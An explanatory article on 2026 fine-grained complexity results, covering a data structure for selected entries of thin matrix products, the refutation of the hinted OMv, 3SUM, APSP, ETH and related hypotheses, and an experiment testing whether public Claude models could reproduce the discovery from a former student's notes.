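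The box of a leaf has the same products as the leaf at the entry's inner levels, from the right end up to and including the t-th product other than P₀. Each inner level further to the left has a star, which stands for any of the ten products. For example, when m = 4 and t = 2, a leaf with P₁₂, P₀, P₃₁ and P₂₂ at the four inner levels belongs to the box ★ ★ P₃₁ P₂₂, because P₃₁ is the second product from the right other than P₀. This box contains 100 leaves. A leaf with P₀, P₂₃, P₀ and P₁₁ belongs to the box ★ P₂₃ P₀ P₁₁, which contains ten. At the outer levels, all of the entry's leaves and boxes have the same products.

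The rule gives six patterns. Each Pᵢⱼ in the table can be any of the nine products other than P₀, so every pattern stands for 81 boxes.

| Pattern at the inner levels | Boxes | Leaves per box | Leaves in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ★ ★ Pᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ | 81 | 100 | 8,100 |
| ★ Pᵢⱼ P₀ Pᵢⱼ | 81 | 10 | 810 |
| ★ Pᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ P₀ | 81 | 10 | 810 |
| Pᵢⱼ P₀ P₀ Pᵢⱼ | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| Pᵢⱼ P₀ Pᵢⱼ P₀ | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| Pᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ P₀ P₀ | 81 | 1 | 81 |

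The 486 boxes contain 9,963 leaves. No leaf appears twice, because the reading stops at exactly one place for each leaf. The data structure reads the entry's other 37 leaves, which have order 0 or 1, directly. It therefore adds up 523 numbers, more than the 256 multiplications of the direct method. With t = 1, it would need only one leaf and 36 boxes, but it would have to compute more boxes during preparation.

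Entries can share a box because the box's address does not record which levels are inner. Suppose there are three levels, with m = 2 and t = 1. The box ★ P₂₁ P₁₃ serves the entry z₀ z₂₁ z₀, whose inner levels are the first and third. It also serves z₀ z₀ z₁₃, whose inner levels are the first and second.

The preparation builds large boxes from smaller ones, starting with single leaves. To compute the total for ★ ★ P₃₁ P₂₂, it replaces the second star with each of the ten products in turn and adds the totals of the ten resulting boxes. It always replaces the last star, because replacing the first star with P₀ would leave a star to the right of a P₀, and no box has this form.

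A star has to include P₀, so boxes contain leaves of several orders. The box ★ ★ P₃₁ P₂₂, for instance, has one leaf of order 2, 18 of order 3 and 81 of order 4. If a star stood only for the other nine products, all the leaves in a box would have P₀ at the same levels, and an entry would need a separate box for each possible set of those levels. When t is small, there are about 2^m such sets, which is √D. Each request would then take about √D steps, so N²/√D requests would take about N² steps, no fewer than writing out the whole product.

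### The limit at N^0.1204

Raising t leaves fewer boxes to prepare but more numbers to add for each request. For the bounds with D^0.063 and D^0.437, Alman and Vassilevska Williams set t to m/9, rounded up, and the number of levels L to 21m. When m = 9, answering a request means adding only 82 numbers, while the direct method takes 262,144 multiplications. But at this size there are about six boxes for every entry of the product, so the preparation saves nothing until m is larger.

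As with the simpler algorithm, a higher ratio of L to m increases the saving but requires N to be a higher power of D. The table gives some of the combinations that Alman and Vassilevska Williams calculated. The last three columns show the factor by which the preparation time falls below N², up to logarithmic factors, for three request times.

| L/m | Largest D | Requests in D^0.10 | Requests in D^0.43 | Requests in D^0.90 |
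|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | N^0.029 | D^0.0205 | D^0.1175 | D^0.3095 |
| 21 | N^0.056 | D^0.0112 | D^0.0640 | D^0.1685 |
| 15 | N^0.079 | D^0.0061 | D^0.0354 | D^0.0932 |
| 12 | N^0.099 | D^0.0028 | D^0.0160 | D^0.0423 |
| 10.5 | N^0.114 | D^0.0007 | D^0.0043 | D^0.0114 |

The saving disappears as the ratio approaches 10. At a ratio of 10, a tile has about 10^L entries and so about 10^(L/2) rows. There are about N/10^(L/2) bands of each kind, and each takes 10^L steps to encode. The total is about N·10^(L/2) steps, which is less than N² only if N is greater than 10^(L/2), or 10^(5m). Since D = 4^m, D must be smaller than N^0.1204.

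The data structure works for every exponent below this limit. The time per request can be an arbitrarily small power of D, but a smaller power means a smaller saving in the preparation. The limit comes from Schönhage's ten products and the tiling, and the problem itself may allow a higher one. Majdoddin used the five-product tensor to raise the limit to N^0.172, for online requests too.

### A conjecture about hints

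The data structure also refutes three variants of the Online Matrix–Vector (OMv) conjecture, which Henzinger, Krinninger, Nanongkai and Saranurak proposed in 2015. In the OMv problem, an algorithm receives an n by n matrix of zeros and ones and may spend any polynomial amount of time preprocessing it. It then receives n vectors one at a time and must multiply the matrix by each before seeing the next. The straightforward method takes about n³ steps in total, and the conjecture is that no algorithm takes O(n^(3−ε)) for any ε > 0. *Amortized Cell-Probe Lower Bounds for Dynamic Boolean Problems* (2026) notes that the recent refutations do not disprove the OMv conjecture itself, and *Partially Dynamic Algorithms for Single-Source Temporal Paths* (2026) still bases lower bounds on it.

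The variants come from *Dynamic Matrix Inverse* (van den Brand, Nanongkai and Saranurak, 2019), which studies how to maintain the inverse of an n by n matrix while its entries change. Algorithms for this problem also keep track of determinants, matchings in graphs and which vertices can reach which others. The best one took about n^1.407 steps to change or look up an entry, while OMv gave a lower bound of only about n. The bound is only about n because the n vectors in an OMv problem contain about n² bits and changing one matrix entry conveys only a few, so transferring the problem to the inverse takes about n² changes. Dividing n³ steps among n² changes gives about n steps per change.

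The new conjectures avoid this problem by giving the algorithm a hint, a list of possible vectors, before the actual one. The simplest, called v-hinted Mv, concerns a problem with three phases:

1. The algorithm receives an n by t matrix M of zeros and ones, where t is a power of n smaller than n, and may prepare for any polynomial amount of time.
2. It receives the hint, a t by n matrix V of zeros and ones.
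3. It receives a number i and must return the product of M and column i of V, with every positive entry replaced by 1.

One option is to compute all of MV in phase 2, which takes at least n² steps because MV has n² entries. Another is to wait for i and then compute one matrix–vector product in about nt steps. The conjecture is that no algorithm is polynomially faster than both the first option in phase 2 and the second in phase 3. Van den Brand and colleagues presented it partly as a question, "Is there a better third option?", and left readers to decide whether to believe the answer was no.

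For thin hints (small t), the data structure is a third option. In phase 2 it prepares M and V, with N = n and D = t, in about n²/t^0.063 steps. In phase 3 it computes the n entries of column i in about n·t^0.437 steps. For t = n^0.05, the two phases take about n^1.997 and n^1.022 steps, instead of n² and n^1.05. The argument works for t up to n^(1/18), and with smaller savings when t is any fixed power of n below n^0.1204. The offline algorithm could not start until i arrived in phase 3, and its almost n² steps would take far too long there.

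In the second conjecture, phase 2 forms M by choosing t columns of a matrix the algorithm already has. The same argument applies, since M and V are both available by the end of that phase. The third conjecture is about computing a single number, the product of a row vector, a matrix and a column vector, with hints for all three. If the hints for the row and column vectors have dimensions t₁ and t₂, the conjecture fails whenever t₁ = t₂^c for a fixed c below 0.1204.

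### Which lower bounds survive

An algorithm for dynamic matrix inverse can solve the hinted problem by inserting V with t updates and reading the answer with one query. For thin hints, the first conjecture therefore implied that, in the worst case, an update takes about n²/t steps or a query takes about nt steps. Van den Brand and colleagues derived a similar trade-off for every size of hint.

The main lower bounds survive. The bound of n^1.528 for changing a column and reading a row comes from the hint size t at which updates and queries take equally long, about n^0.53. The data structure can handle only much thinner hints. Faster matrix multiplication cannot bring this t below √n, because MV always has n² entries to write. The bound of n^1.407 for changing and looking up single entries relies on the third conjecture with t₁t₂ at about n^1.41. Since t₂ is less than n, t₁ is at least about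 n^0.41, so this bound also survives.

Only the bounds for very fast queries lose their support. Sankowski's 2004 algorithm, for example, can change an entry of the matrix in about n^1.9 steps and look up an entry of the inverse in about n^0.1. The conjectures had implied that this was optimal. They fail for thin hints, but this does not give a faster algorithm, because the reductions go from the hinted problems to matrix inverse and not the other way.

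Two later results relied on the same part of the trade-offs. Haeupler, Long and Saranurak used it to prove limits on data structures that report approximate distances in a graph that only gains or only loses edges. The conjectures had ruled out any update time polynomially below n² when the approximation factor is below 5/3 and queries take n^(o(1)) steps. The surviving cases of the conjectures still rule out n^1.87, or n^1.82 after Majdoddin extended the refutation to hints up to about n^0.172. Van den Brand, Song and Zhou showed that their method for updating attention, the central operation in many language models, was optimal under a variant of the second conjecture. For thin hints, that result now needs a new hypothesis.

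## Which hypotheses fell and which did not

The new algorithms for 3SUM and APSP affect dozens of other problems. Problems that reduce to 3SUM, APSP or Exact Triangle also get faster algorithms. If the only known reduction goes the other way, the problem loses evidence that it is hard but does not get a faster algorithm. Other famous hypotheses, including those about satisfiability, had no known connection of this kind, but separate algorithms had refuted several of them by mid-November 2026.

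### Problems with faster algorithms

Problems equivalent to APSP now have truly subcubic algorithms. They include finding the second-shortest simple path between two points, computing the radius of a network, and checking whether a set of distances satisfies the triangle inequality. The table lists some other gains that Alman and Vassilevska Williams derive. It omits factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of the input size.

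| Problem | Task | Earlier time | New time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative Triangle | Decide whether a weighted graph has a triangle of negative total weight | n³ | n^(3−ε) |
| Tree Edit Distance | Find the cheapest way to turn one labelled tree into another | n³ | n^2.9995 |
| (min,+)-convolution | For each k, find the smallest a[i] + b[j] with i + j = k | n² | n^(2−ε) |
| 0/1 Knapsack | Pack the most valuable selection of n items into capacity t | n + t² | n + t^(2−ε) |
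| Zero-Weight 6-Clique | Find six vertices whose 15 edge weights sum to zero | n⁶ | n^5.9966 |
| MonoConvolution | For each i, decide whether some j has a[j] = b[i−j] = c[i] | n^1.5 | n^1.4999 |

Combining the solutions for two halves of a knapsack's items is a (min,+)-convolution with the signs reversed. If a[i] is the best value that one half can give at capacity i, and b[j] is the best value for the other half at capacity j, then the best value for all the items at capacity k is the largest a[i] + b[j] with i + j = k. The convolution reduces both to 3SUM and to the (min,+)-product, so a fast algorithm for either alone would have given a fast algorithm for the convolution.

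Zero-Weight 6-Clique on n vertices can be reduced to Exact Triangle. Each pair of vertices becomes one vertex of a new graph with about n² vertices, and a clique of six becomes a triangle. Exact Triangle on N vertices takes N^2.9983 steps, so with N = n², Zero-Weight 6-Clique takes about n^5.9966.

3XOR, a variant of 3SUM that uses bit strings instead of numbers, is not known to reduce to 3SUM, but the same method solves it. Majdoddin lowered the exponent of its running time to 1.99451.

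### Real-valued inputs

The hypotheses for real numbers, which Chan, Vassilevska Williams and Xu had considered safer than those for integers, were also refuted. Alman and Vassilevska Williams give Las Vegas algorithms that run in expected time n^1.998 for 3SUM and n^2.998 for APSP, the (min,+)-product and Exact Triangle. The algorithms only compare, add and subtract the real numbers.

These algorithms replace hashing with a trick that Fredman introduced in 1976. Suppose one route from i to j has edges of length 3.5 and 8, and another has edges of length 5 and 4.2. The second route is shorter because 5 + 4.2 < 3.5 + 8. This rearranges to 5 − 3.5 < 8 − 4.2, where the left side depends only on edges at i and the right side only on edges at j. An algorithm can therefore compute the differences for each vertex separately, sort them all into one list, and replace each difference with its position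 in the list.

Comparing two positions can be turned into counting triangles. To compare positions 3 and 6 in a list of eight, we divide the list into halves, quarters and so on, and make each block, including the whole list, a middle vertex. We join i to the blocks that have position 3 in their left half, and j to the blocks that have position 6 in their right half. Then i and j share exactly one block, the whole list. If the first position were larger than the second, they would share none. If the middle vertices also record which routes the algorithm is comparing, the number of triangles through i and j is the number of stopovers that beat a given one.

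The original algorithm picks its first candidates by random sampling. Chan and colleagues removed the randomness. Their version starts from any stopover between i and j. If the stopovers are ranked from best to worst, the ones that beat it have, on average, at most half its rank. When the algorithm cuts the list of stopovers in two, at least one part contains some of these better stopovers with an average rank no higher than before. The algorithm finds that part by counting triangles, and keeps cutting until it can search what remains directly. Each round halves the candidate's rank, so about log n rounds find the best stopover. This gives a deterministic algorithm for real APSP that takes n^2.9997 steps, and a similar argument gives a truly subquadratic one for real 3SUM.

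### Directed graphs without weights

When every edge has length 1, Zwick's 2002 algorithm already solved APSP in about n^2.5275 steps, far fewer than n³. For pairs of vertices at a distance of about ℓ, it picks roughly n/ℓ random vertices, which almost certainly include one on a shortest path for every such pair. It then computes a (min,+)-product of an n by n/ℓ matrix and an n/ℓ by n matrix, with entries of at most about ℓ. Trying each chosen vertex as a stopover for every pair takes n³/ℓ steps, which is fast for long distances. For short distances, it is faster to write each distance s as x^s and use ordinary matrix multiplication, which takes about ℓ times as long as multiplying matrices of plain numbers. The algorithm is slowest at the distance where the two methods take equally long.

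The new (min,+)-product algorithm speeds up the first method. It cuts the long, thin product into square ones and saves a power of n on each, so the two methods now take equal time at a shorter distance, and that time is lower. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, this is the first improvement on Zwick's algorithm that does not come from faster multiplication of rectangular matrices. The improvement also refutes a separate hypothesis about this problem.

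The argument works for any value of the matrix exponent ω. A converse result, that a faster algorithm for the unweighted problem would give one for weighted APSP, assumed ω = 2 and an unproved conjecture in combinatorics. As Maier reports, OpenAI proved on 24 November that ω is at least 9/4. This rules out ω = 2, so the proof of the converse no longer applies. Both hypotheses are false anyway, but a further speed-up of the unweighted problem would not automatically carry over to the weighted one.

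### Problems that only lost their evidence

Nobody knows whether a truly subquadratic algorithm can decide if any three of n given points in the plane lie on a line. A standard reduction from 3SUM to this problem turns each number x into the point (x, x³). Three different points on this curve lie on a line exactly when their x-coordinates sum to zero. For example, −9, 2 and 7 become (−9, −729), (2, 8) and (7, 343), which lie on a line of slope 67. A fast algorithm for collinear points would therefore solve 3SUM quickly, but a fast algorithm for 3SUM handles only points on this curve, not points in general.

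Lower bounds of this kind have become "vacuous", as Fischer wrote in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* (2026). The reductions are still correct, but they start from a problem that is no longer hard. In October Fischer tried to rebuild many of the geometric lower bounds on the k-AP hypothesis, according to which, for k ≥ 4, no algorithm can find k equally spaced numbers in a subset of {1, …, N} in O(N^(2−ε)) steps.

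One example is the problem of moving a long rod past obstacles. The old proof built three parallel walls with holes, and the rod could get through only if three holes lined up. Lined-up holes corresponded to a solution of 3SUM. The new version uses four walls, and the rod can get through holes at 5, 7, 9 and 11 because these numbers are equally spaced. The proof barely changes, so it could stay in courses on the subject. Fischer could not cover the problem of collinear points.

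The repair lasted only weeks, until Fischer's *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted both the k-AP and Hyperclique hypotheses in November. In the simplest case of the Hyperclique problem, we are given a list of triples of n vertices and must find four vertices whose triples are all on the list. Brute force takes n⁴ steps. Fischer gives a simple algorithm that takes n^3.99999 steps and a more careful analysis that lowers the exponent to 3.9583. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) also refutes this case. Finding four equally spaced numbers up to N reduces to this problem with about √N vertices, so any saving on n⁴ is also a saving on N².

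Fischer had trusted the k-AP hypothesis partly because fast matrix multiplication combines three arrays of numbers, while this problem combines four, and nobody had extended the technique to it. Austrin, Kaski and Kubjas had proved that algorithms combining the four arrays in one fixed order need about n⁴ steps. The new algorithm splits the count into many smaller counts, some of which are subtracted, and computes each one in whichever of two orders takes fewer steps. The lower bound was correct but did not cover algorithms that mix orders.

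### Why some problems seemed different

In early October, Alman and Vassilevska Williams said that their method did not affect satisfiability, Orthogonal Vectors (OV) or k-SUM for k of at least 4. OV asks whether a list of n vectors of zeros and ones contains two that never have a 1 in the same position. The textbook method compares all pairs.

They gave three reasons to think that these problems might need other techniques:

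- **Decision trees.** Researchers already knew that 3SUM, APSP and Exact Triangle need far fewer comparisons than the textbook algorithms make. Nothing similar is known for satisfiability or OV. It is known for k-SUM, so this reason does not apply there.
- **Short proofs.** A co-nondeterministic algorithm checks a supplied proof that the answer is no. For 3SUM this takes about n^1.5 steps, and for APSP and Exact Triangle n^((3+ω)/2), which is n^2.625 for ω = 9/4. The known methods for satisfiability and OV are no faster than solving the problem outright. Under a hypothesis called NSETH, which says that this cannot change for satisfiability, no deterministic fine-grained reduction leads from satisfiability or OV to 3SUM or APSP.
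- **Self-reductions.** An instance of 3SUM can be broken into smaller instances of the same problem. Nobody knows how to do this for k-SUM when k is 4 or more.

The second reason applies only to checkers that make no random choices, because a randomized checker can verify an answer to satisfiability in about 2^(n/2) steps. All three reasons concern which techniques might work, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams did not present them as proof that the remaining problems were hard.

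### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

About three weeks later, on 26 October, OpenAI announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), according to *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the next day, with an algorithm that counts the solutions of a 3-SAT formula in 2^o(n) steps. An internal Claude model had found the core of that result on 16 October, in a run of 14 million output tokens without human input.

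Under ETH, 3-SAT on n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns k-SAT, where each clause has up to k literals. Under SETH, for every ε > 0 there is a k for which k-SAT cannot be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps, so the time needed approaches 2^n as k grows. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH also refutes SETH. OpenAI's algorithm also refutes SETH directly, because it works for every fixed k. As Lance Fortnow explains on Computational Complexity, it takes about 2^(O(n log log n/√(log n))) steps, which is below 2^(n/2) once n is large enough.

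The gain grows slowly with the number of variables. Ignoring the constant, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million variables and 0.66n for 2^100. The result also does not extend to every problem that reduces to 3-SAT. Subset Sum still takes about 2^(n/2) steps and the Travelling Salesman problem about 2^n, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with a weaker hypothesis, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990. The paper proves SH equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(n^(1−ε))) steps for any ε > 0. OpenAI's algorithm is not fast enough to refute this. Most old lower bounds would survive in a slightly weaker form. For example, if a reduction turns a formula of size s into an instance of size N = s², ETH ruled out algorithms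 that take 2^o(√N) steps, and SH still rules out algorithms that take 2^(N^0.49) steps.

### Why Orthogonal Vectors did not fall too

SETH was the main reason to believe that OV takes quadratic time. The reduction, due to Williams, splits the variables of a formula into two halves and makes a vector for every assignment to each half. The vector has one position per clause, with a 1 if the assignment fails to satisfy that clause. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) illustrates this with the formula

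(x₁ ∨ y₁) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ y₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬y₁).

Setting x₁ to false and x₂ to true satisfies the last two clauses, so the vector is (1, 0, 0). Setting y₁ to true and y₂ to false satisfies only the first clause, so the vector is (0, 1, 1). The two vectors have no 1 in common, so together the assignments satisfy the formula. If both y's are false instead, their vector is (1, 1, 0), and the first clause fails because both vectors have a 1 in the first position.

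Each half of the variables has 2^(n/2) assignments, so a truly subquadratic algorithm for OV would solve satisfiability in exponentially fewer than 2^n steps. The converse does not follow. A fast satisfiability algorithm does not help with an arbitrary list of vectors, because the list need not come from a small formula.

OV has nevertheless lost much of its support. The Hyperclique hypothesis had given separate evidence that OV is hard in moderate dimensions, and Fischer lists this lower bound among those that lost their basis. The argument from short proofs also fails, because a fast algorithm for k-SAT needs no supplied proof and so refutes NSETH too.

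The remaining evidence for the hypothesis is that nobody has found a truly subquadratic algorithm. Researchers still use it. For example, *The Power of Bidegeneracy for Hypergraph Data Structures* (2026) derives new lower bounds from it. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* tries to support it again with a new assumption about formulas whose clause width grows with the logarithm of the number of variables. The October algorithms need a fixed clause width, so they do not cover such formulas.

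Majdoddin found a fairly sharp border between OV and the problems whose hypotheses were refuted. In the problems on both sides of it, the input is three lists of vectors of zeros and ones, and the goal is to find one vector from each list such that the three entries in every position satisfy a fixed rule. If the rule is that the entries sum to an even number, the problem is 3XOR, which the new method solves quickly. If the rule is that the three entries are not all 1, OV is the special case in which the third list contains only the all-ones vector. An exhaustive computation showed that every rule of this type either is an equation of a kind the method can handle or makes the problem at least as hard as OV.

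### k-SUM and "combinatorial" algorithms

Under the k-SUM hypothesis, finding k numbers with sum zero takes about n^⌈k/2⌉ steps, where ⌈k/2⌉ is k/2 rounded up. Chan and colleagues refuted it for odd k without any self-reduction. For k = 5, they treat the problem as a lopsided 3SUM problem with n² pairwise sums, n single numbers, and another n² pairwise sums as queries. To beat the textbook time of n³, they must answer each query in fewer than n steps. Their first 3SUM algorithm was too slow, so they had to reduce its time per query. For k = 4, the same approach takes almost n³ steps, which is worse than the textbook n². The hypothesis therefore still stands for even k, although 4-SUM, like OV, has lost a lower bound that relied on hypercliques.

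Another way to save the old hypotheses would be to restrict them to "combinatorial" algorithms, which roughly means practical ones that avoid fast matrix multiplication. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention this option because most of the field's reductions are combinatorial. They do not know whether truly faster combinatorial algorithms exist.

For 3SUM, the answer now depends on the definition. The algorithm of Chan and colleagues treats a number as the set of places where its binary form has a 1. In binary, 5 is 0101 and 10 is 1010. They have no 1s in the same place, so their sum, 1111 or 15, is the union of the two sets. The algorithm repeatedly scrambles the numbers at random until the numbers in a solution have no 1s in the same place. It finds the unions it needs with the trimmed Möbius inversion of 2010, which adds and subtracts overlapping counts. The algorithm takes n^1.965 steps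 and uses neither matrix multiplication nor the fast Fourier transform.

The algorithm is combinatorial if that term excludes only those two tools, but not if it excludes all algebra. Chan and colleagues leave the choice of definition to the reader. A hypothesis that depends on this choice would be hard to test. No comparable algorithm is known for APSP.

### Success or loss for the field

Alman and Vassilevska Williams call their result "a great success for fine-grained complexity". They write that the hypotheses "were made to be tested" and that the reductions turned one new algorithm into faster ones for many problems, which is correct for everything in the table above. Without the reductions, an algorithm for selected entries of a thin matrix product would have been a technical curiosity, and somebody would have had to improve Tree Edit Distance and Knapsack separately.

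But the field had also explained why algorithms had stopped improving, and many of those explanations no longer hold. Nothing comparable has replaced the 3SUM hypothesis as a reason to think that finding three collinear points takes quadratic time. Fischer notes that colleagues lost, "overnight", lower bounds they had planned to teach that semester. Gasarch, on the blog Computational Complexity, suggests with a hesitant "Yeah(?)" that the faster algorithms are good news.

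Fischer defends the hypotheses as markers of the current frontier that show researchers where to focus, whether or not they are true. On this view, a lower bound based on 3SUM was always advice to attack 3SUM first. That advice was good because the reductions had identified sparse triangles as the problem to solve, though many researchers had taken the same reductions as evidence that sparse triangles were hard. The defence also gives up the stronger claim, common in the field, that the known algorithms are essentially optimal.

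The replacement hypotheses are weaker evidence than the ones they replace. ETH had survived 27 years of attempts to refute it, whereas the k-AP hypothesis was proposed in 2026 and refuted the same year. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues for lower bounds that need no hypothesis, and proves some for OV and hypercliques. These bounds hold only for circuits with a fixed number of layers, a far weaker model than an ordinary computer.

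## Whether the internal model was needed

About a week after posting the write-up, Vassilevska Williams argued that Anthropic's internal model wasn't needed for the result. She thought people in the field could have proved it quickly with public versions of Claude, and might eventually have proved it without AI. She had come up with the central idea years earlier, it was in a former student's notes, and researchers already knew how to get from the matrix problem to 3SUM and APSP. To show that the rest was easy, she gave the notes to two public models.

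### A plan that failed on other identities

When van den Brand, Nanongkai and Saranurak proposed the hinted OMv conjectures in 2019, Vassilevska Williams was convinced that the conjectures were false. She had a simple plan for refuting them, which she says was exactly the approach that Claude later used. She tried it without success on the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors, the identities behind the best bounds for matrix multiplication at the time. She kept telling her students that the conjectures were false and that this plan would prove it.

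One of the students, Shyan Akmal, tried the plan on a few more tensors in 2022 and 2023, but these attempts failed too. Akmal wrote them up, and nobody touched the notes after March 2023. When Vassilevska Williams saw Claude's proof three and a half years later, she was angry with herself.

The plan lacked a suitable tensor, and Coppersmith's 1982 paper contains two that work. The paper was fairly well known, but there was reason to try other tensors first, because later methods for thin matrices can handle a much larger inner dimension. By that measure, which is the usual one, the identity that worked was one of the weaker ones.

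The claim to have nearly made this discovery is stronger than most such claims, because the notes are older than the proof. Vassilevska Williams thinks others may have had the same idea, but she doesn't name anyone.

### The experiment

Vassilevska Williams used two public models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. She told them not to use the internet. She also had to switch off their access to her earlier chats, because she and Alman had used Claude throughout their work on the write-up.

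The first prompt was an instruction to combine the approach in Akmal's notes with one of Coppersmith's two tensors and refute the hinted OMv conjectures. It came with the notes, Coppersmith's paper and the paper that proposed the conjectures.

The second prompt described a graph with two parts of n vertices each and a third part of n^τ vertices, for a small τ. The edges to the small part could be dense, but there were at most about n^(2−τ/2) edges between the large parts. The question was whether the same approach could determine which of those edges lay in a triangle in O(n^(2−ε)) steps.

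In the third prompt, she attached Chan and Xu's paper on reductions from Exact Triangle and asked whether the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses were now false. She considers this prompt unnecessary because researchers in the field already knew the answer. Both models answered that the hypotheses were false, but expressed doubt because the conclusion seemed too extraordinary.

| Task | Akmal's notes | Runs per model | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
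|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refute the hinted OMv conjectures | yes | 1 | 19 min 44 s | 27 min 1 s |
| Find triangles in sparse lopsided graphs | yes | 1 | 30 min 44 s | about 45 min |
| Draw the consequences for 3SUM and APSP | yes | 1 | about 10 min | about 10 min |
| Refute the hinted OMv conjectures | no | 3 | failed | failed |

The first two tasks took Fable about 50 minutes in total and Opus about 72. Vassilevska Williams therefore estimates that she and Akmal were about one "Claude-hour" away from the result.

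The last row of the table is a control. The models received the same instruction and the other two files, but not the notes, and all six attempts failed. In one, Fable answered that it had tried for a long time and did not believe this route led to a refutation.

These failures make the successes more credible. If the models had seen the new proof in their training data or in an old chat, they should not have needed the notes. The control also shows that telling the models to refute something did not by itself lead them to produce a bad proof.

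The numbers are small, however. If the notes made no difference and two of the eight attempts at the first task were going to succeed anyway, the chance that those would be the two attempts with notes is 1 in 28. For either model alone, with one success in four attempts, the corresponding chance is 1 in 4. This is fair evidence that the notes helped, but one run with notes per model is weak evidence of how often they would be enough. Vassilevska Williams has no doubt that the experiment would keep succeeding if repeated. Nobody seems to have published a replication or a detailed reply. Gasarch's November post on Computational Complexity does not discuss whether others could have found the algorithms.

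### What else the prompts gave away

Vassilevska Williams says the prompts contained only the notes and a paper that she and Akmal already knew. This is true of the files, but she chose the files and the tasks after she had seen the proof.

The most valuable hint was probably Coppersmith's paper. In March 2023, she and Akmal had a plan and a large literature on tensors, but no indication of which tensor would work. Majdoddin's later results suggest that most of the candidate tensors would have failed. The control left out the plan but included the paper. She does not report the opposite control, with the notes but without the paper, which would be much closer to the position she and Akmal were in.

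The second prompt also contributed a real step by supplying the next target. Refuting the first hinted conjecture does not by itself give a fast algorithm for 3SUM. Each request in the hinted problem returns a whole column of n entries, so going through all n columns takes at least n² steps. For 3SUM, the algorithm has to find a sparse set of entries in fewer than n² steps, so it must skip most of every column. The prompt specified this task, with the same small middle part and edge density as in the write-up. Alman and Vassilevska Williams say in the write-up that earlier reductions had concentrated on graphs of other shapes.

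The third prompt included the claim that Chan and Xu's reductions also work for these lopsided graphs, but the authors had to modify the construction in the write-up to make that true. This does not weaken the argument, because the randomized reduction that Vassilevska Williams and Xu published in 2020 already had suitable parameters.

A Claude-hour is therefore the time the work takes once someone has chosen the right idea, the right paper and the right problem. A research group with ten abandoned ideas, ten papers that might contain the missing ingredient and ten conjectures to attack would have 1,000 combinations to try, which would take one model about six weeks at an hour each. An AI company could easily afford that, and so could many universities, but someone would have to think it worth doing.

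### Where the internal model got the plan

Vassilevska Williams says that Claude could not have found the algorithm without the work and intuitions of people in her field. She is clearly right about the ingredients, since the recursion, the identity, the method for thin matrices and the reductions were all in published papers.

Vassilevska Williams does not mention any publication that contains the plan itself. Akmal's notes were an unfinished draft on Overleaf, a website for writing papers together, and she had otherwise passed the idea on by telling students about it. Some trace of it could still have reached the model's training data, and outsiders cannot check whether it did.

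The control suggests that the published literature did not contain the plan in an easily usable form. Fable and Opus had Coppersmith's paper and the conjectures to refute, but failed in all six attempts. The internal model succeeded without the notes and with much less guidance. Its instructions were to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, so it had to find both the target and the plan. It most likely put the plan together from published parts, as Vassilevska Williams had done several years before.

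If so, her experiment supports only the narrower claim that people who already had the plan didn't need the internal model. A public model was enough when given the notes, but the internal model is the only system known to have succeeded without them.

Fable or Opus might also have found the plan if given as many tokens as the internal model used. Its session ran to 16 million tokens, which would take about 44 hours at an assumed speed of 100 tokens per second, while none of the successful runs on the public models lasted longer than about 45 minutes. The most direct test would be to give Fable or Opus the original question about cryptography and let it run for as long as the internal model did. The test needs a model trained before October 2026, since newer ones may have learned the answer from the write-up.

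### Whether anyone would have found it

The experiment shows that people could have found the algorithm with public tools. It is harder to say whether they would have found it soon, and most of the evidence from before October 2026 suggests they were not looking for it.

The final step was even part of an MIT course. *All Edge Sparse Triangles, Exact Triangle*, a set of lecture notes by Vassilevska Williams from October 2024, covers Exact Triangle and the listing of triangles in sparse graphs. The lecture's stated goal is to show that both problems are hard under the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, so the students were learning the reductions as a reason not to expect a fast method for sparse triangles.

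In February 2026, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues called the 3SUM hypothesis a "long-standing barrier" in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, and studied what an algorithm can still achieve if it may process some of the numbers in advance. Vassilevska Williams, a co-author, had believed for years that the hinted OMv conjectures were false and had a plan that would eventually refute the 3SUM hypothesis as well, but in her published work she still treated 3SUM as an obstacle to get around. The 2026 programme of FOCS, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, includes a paper called *3SUM Is Really Hard*.

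Language models could have completed the plan, but neither Vassilevska Williams nor Akmal, who had it, had used them for research. Vassilevska Williams began only recently, after some friends and colleagues, including her former student Yinzhan Xu, published an explanation of a proof they had obtained from ChatGPT. More people close to her were starting to use models this way, so she might well have given Akmal's notes to one within a year or two, if she had remembered them and thought them worth another try.

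Vassilevska Williams also believes that, with more time, people would inevitably have reached Coppersmith's paper and found a proof without AI. Few methods for thin matrices are well known, and anyone who tried them all would have come to Coppersmith's. But neither she nor Akmal did so in the three and a half years after March 2023, and she says nobody pushed hard enough.

Such delays look stranger in hindsight than they are. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), the physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel says of new ideas in mathematics that "one never quite knows how hard they are to find until they're found". The notes are dated early enough that hindsight could not have influenced them. But it can still make the decision to return to them look obvious, when before September 2026 they were one failed attempt among the many that any researcher accumulates.

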